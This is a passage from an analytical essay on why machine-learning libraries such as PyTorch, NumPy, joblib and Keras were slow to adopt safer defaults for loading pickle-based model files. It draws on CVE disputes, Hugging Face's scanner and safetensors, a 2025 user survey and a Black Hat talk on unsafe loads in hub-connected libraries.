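The scikit-learn case fits this explanation well. People who objected to the CVE relied on the documentation, and `joblib.load` did not get a safer default. A reply in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* shows that the argument was still in use in 2025.

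NumPy does not fit this explanation. Its manual also described the danger, but the developers still changed the default, so documenting a danger doesn't stop developers from removing it.

Documentation may still have made the problem less urgent. People can cite it to dispute a CVE or to justify not requesting one, and the 2021 requests to PyTorch seem to have been made without a CVE. But a CVE was neither sufficient nor necessary for a change, since `joblib.load` did not change despite having one and AUTOMATIC1111 added a check without one.

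The argument is a justification only if users can do the checking. Kellas and colleagues checked ner-english-fast, a flair model with more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner had marked some of its imports as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, they went through its operations by hand and then read flair's source code to see whether a flair model should contain them. Few users could do this for one model, and nobody would do it for every model they try.

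### Safer loading broke old files

When developers tighten a default, some users' files immediately stop loading, whereas an attack might never happen. Kellas and colleagues report that "pressure from end-users" is one reason library maintainers, such as flair's, have turned off PyTorch's restricted mode.

The amount of disruption each change would cause fits the table better than any other explanation. NumPy and AUTOMATIC1111 could restrict loading without much disruption, and both did so within months of the request. Hugging Face's scanner did not stop any file from loading. PyTorch had to deal with far more kinds of files and took years. Models saved with joblib would not have loaded without pickle, and joblib's default did not change.

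This pattern is only suggestive, because it is easy to call a change a small burden once somebody has made it. For PyTorch, Kellas and colleagues measured the burden only after the default had changed.

Some developers accepted the risk of breaking things, as SUSE did when it restricted its own copy of NumPy. According to Snyk, people had downloaded NumPy nearly 4 million times in the previous three months.

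Compatibility also doesn't explain delays in changes that left old files readable. One example is PyTorch's optional setting, which took 20 months. Another is the change to torch.hub, which downloads a model's code from GitHub and runs it. According to *pypi torch 2.11.0*, PyTorch's notes for a 2026 release, torch.hub used to run code from untrusted repositories by default with only a warning. It now asks the user for confirmation first. Trail of Bits had written to PyTorch Hub's maintainers about untrusted models five years before that release. Asking for confirmation can interrupt a program that runs unattended, but it did not make anyone's saved models unreadable.

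The lack of a convenient substitute was a real problem for users until September 2022. On its scanning page, Hugging Face listed general-purpose formats such as MsgPack and Protobuf, but users would have had to work out how to store a model in them. Hugging Face predicted that finding "a new format everyone is happy with" would take time. Safetensors came out soon afterwards, and its design is simple enough that PyTorch's developers or a large AI company could probably have made something similar years earlier.

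Many people did not switch even when switching was easy. Casey and colleagues found that 83.5% of the proposals from Hugging Face's conversion tool were still open and that owners had accepted only 13.9%. Accepting a proposal added a safetensors file without removing the old one, and 98.7% of the converted repositories still had their PyTorch files.

Some owners had good reasons to hesitate. In the 27 proposals that at least two people discussed, a major concern was whether the converted model still worked properly. Other repositories may have had no active owner. The share of accepted proposals rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, so people were becoming more willing to convert.

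### Nobody knew of any victims

Developers have limited time, so it makes sense for them to deal first with attacks that are already happening. For most of this period, there was little good evidence that malicious models had harmed anyone.

Red Hat's handling of the NumPy flaw fits this explanation. The company thought serious harm unlikely and took more than nine months to release the safer default, while SUSE took about a month. Red Hat's release schedule may account for some of the difference.

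But NumPy's developers, Hugging Face and AUTOMATIC1111 all acted without waiting for a confirmed attack.

PyTorch's developers probably did not wait for an attack before deciding to change the default, although mikaylagawarecki cited the ByteDance incident when announcing the new one. They were already telling users in PyTorch 2.4, in July 2024, that the default would change, and ByteDance confirmed the incident in October. The incident may have helped Gawarecki explain the decision.

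The argument is also much stronger for an individual user than for a hub or framework. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one in ten million downloads contained a working payload. Someone who loaded one model a day would encounter a payload about once in 27,000 years. Repositories that offer only pickles have more than 400 million downloads a month, so more than 40 of those would be malicious. A researcher could reasonably ignore the risk, but the people who ran the hub or wrote the loading function could not.

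### The warnings reached the wrong people

Most of the early warnings, including "Sour Pickles", were for programmers and security specialists. Someone who learned machine learning from tutorials could easily miss all of them.

This explains why many users were unaware of the danger, but it can't explain PyTorch's delay. Trail of Bits wrote to the maintainers directly, and PyTorch's own users asked for safer loading a few weeks later. Awareness also didn't always change behavior. Stable Diffusion users worried constantly about malicious files but still shared models from anonymous sources.

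Even people who adopted safetensors did not necessarily do so for safety. Casey and colleagues quote a developer who said that faster loading into "WebUI" mattered more than the precaution. The developer probably meant AUTOMATIC1111's program, which already checked pickles, so the remark is probably less careless than it sounds.

### What users thought in 2025

Digregorio and colleagues received 62 completed surveys and analyzed the 53 from people who had loaded or shared models. Of these 53 people, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, 11 worked in related fields, and nine were security specialists. On average, the 53 rated their machine learning expertise at 3.47 out of 5.

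The respondents looked at four short scripts that loaded a shared model. Two used Keras, with `safe_mode` on or off, and two used PyTorch, with `weights_only` on or off. For each script, they rated their comfort from 1 to 10 and explained any discomfort.

| Script | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
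| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant, and the effect was about twice as large for Keras as for PyTorch.

Both settings block the simplest attacks, so people were right to feel safer with them on. But they seem to have concluded from the word "safe" that the danger was almost gone. With `safe_mode` on, only four of the 44 respondents from outside security still worried about code execution. Digregorio and colleagues had found several ways around that setting. In one, the layers listed in a model file included a Python function that starts other programs, and Keras called that function during loading. Keras's developers fixed this in version 3.9.

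In the two scripts with the protection off, 16 fewer people worried about code execution with PyTorch than with Keras, even though the PyTorch script put no restriction on the pickle. This is probably because `safe_mode=False` looks like a warning, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about what to load. The scripts also differed in other ways, so the survey only suggests that the name made the difference.

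Hubs had a similar effect. Thirty-nine respondents said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which has security scanners. The researchers tested those scanners by uploading their own attacks, with permission. Two of the attacks used the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, and Hugging Face labeled both files "Safe".

The survey has limits besides its small sample. Respondents could choose their worries from a list, which may have reminded some of a danger they would not have thought of themselves. They also rated both versions of each script, so the contrast may have influenced their answers. Still, most recognized the danger when a setting had an alarming name, and many stopped worrying when somebody else seemed to have dealt with it. These results don't fit the idea that users had never heard of the problem.

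### Everyone expected someone else to act

Several groups can affect whether a malicious model does harm. A publisher chooses the format, a hub distributes the file, a framework provides the loading function, a library decides how to call it, and a user chooses the model. Each can truthfully say that another group could prevent the attack more easily.

In *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, a 2024 talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia, Zhou examined the libraries in the middle of this chain. He reviewed the code of 33 libraries that worked with Hugging Face's hub and reported 58 unsafe pickle loads in 15 of them, but in his own breakdown all 58 are in 12 libraries. The other three also loaded pickles, but he counted none of those loads as unsafe.

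Most of the 58 were not easy to exploit through the hub. Zhou could reach only six of them by following Hugging Face's official instructions, and he found no way to reach any of the 24 in Nvidia's NeMo this way. The six were in four libraries, and three of them were in Transformers, Hugging Face's own library.

In one of his demonstrations, the victim only had to load a model with `from_pretrained`. The model's settings file contained the location of some additional data, and Transformers downloaded a pickle from there and loaded it. The affected code called Python's pickle module directly, so a safer default for `torch.load` would not have helped. Some of the unsafe code was Hugging Face's own, which weakens its complaint that other projects had been "largely silent".

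Zhou asked, "Who should take the responsibility?" He wanted Hugging Face to stop automatically downloading files that its scanner had found unsafe, and to review libraries before connecting them to the hub. He wanted library maintainers to avoid pickle, or at least use an allowlist. He advised users to load models only in a sandbox, but doubted that every AI scientist could become a security expert. His emphasis on the hub and libraries seems right, because one change by either protects many people who know nothing about pickle.

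Other groups also relied on each other. Digregorio and colleagues compared five hubs and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning. TensorFlow Hub relied on TensorFlow's model format for security, but TensorFlow's developers leave the risk of untrusted models to users. Someone downloading from an official-looking hub may assume the hub has dealt with that risk.

The researchers discovered that Keras silently ignored `safe_mode` for files in an older format. Google's security team closed their report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", told them not to rely on `safe_mode` for that level of protection, and suggested contacting the Keras developers. The developers acknowledged the problem and fixed it in version 3.11.3, but a less persistent reporter might have given up after Google's answer.

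Shared responsibility does not explain every delay. PyTorch's developers controlled both `torch.save` and `torch.load`, and people had asked them directly for a safer default, so they did not need to wait for a hub. Hugging Face shared control with many others and still introduced a scanner and a new format. The Keras and TensorFlow examples show that people passed the problem to others, but not how much sooner anyone would have fixed it if one group had clearly been in charge.

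### Whether there was an unusual delay at all

Another possibility is that people heeded the warnings at a normal pace. Counting from Epler's post in 2002 makes the delay look longer than it was. The dangers of pickle have been public since 2011, as Kellas and colleagues write, but the early warnings were about servers and caches. Researchers first demonstrated the attack on model files in 2021. Hugging Face had a scanner and a safer format 18 months later, and PyTorch had an optional safe mode a month after that.

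The steps that followed were sensible for a change that breaks existing work. PyTorch introduced an option, improved it, warned users and then changed the default in version 2.6. It called the new default an important security improvement and acknowledged that it broke compatibility. Hugging Face was similarly careful with safetensors. According to EleutherAI, the plan was to make it the default format for saving models only when enough people had installed the safetensors library, so that they could read the new files even with fairly old versions of Transformers.

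There is also no public record of serious harm from malicious models on the hubs. If developers had rushed the change in 2021, they would have inconvenienced many researchers and might not have prevented any attacks.

This is a strong case, but it relies on hindsight. In 2021 nobody could be sure that criminals would show so little interest in model files. The claim that the pace was normal also needs a comparison. NumPy took longer than PyTorch to make its option the default, but its developers faced the same danger and may have been slow for the same reasons. Breaking changes unrelated to pickle would be a better comparison.

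The delay's effects also outlast the change of default, because people keep using old software. Digregorio and colleagues looked at downloads of Keras in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out in March 2025 with important security fixes. The new version was the most downloaded, but two versions from 2023 came next, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Automated systems probably account for many of these. If PyTorch's users update similarly, some will still be using the old default years after version 2.6.

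"A normal pace" fairly describes what Hugging Face and NumPy did, and much of PyTorch's work after October 2022. It is least convincing for the 20 months before PyTorch had even an optional safe mode. PyTorch's maintainers may have had other work that seemed more important, as Gawarecki's later summary of users' requests suggests, but they have not publicly explained how they set their priorities in 2021.
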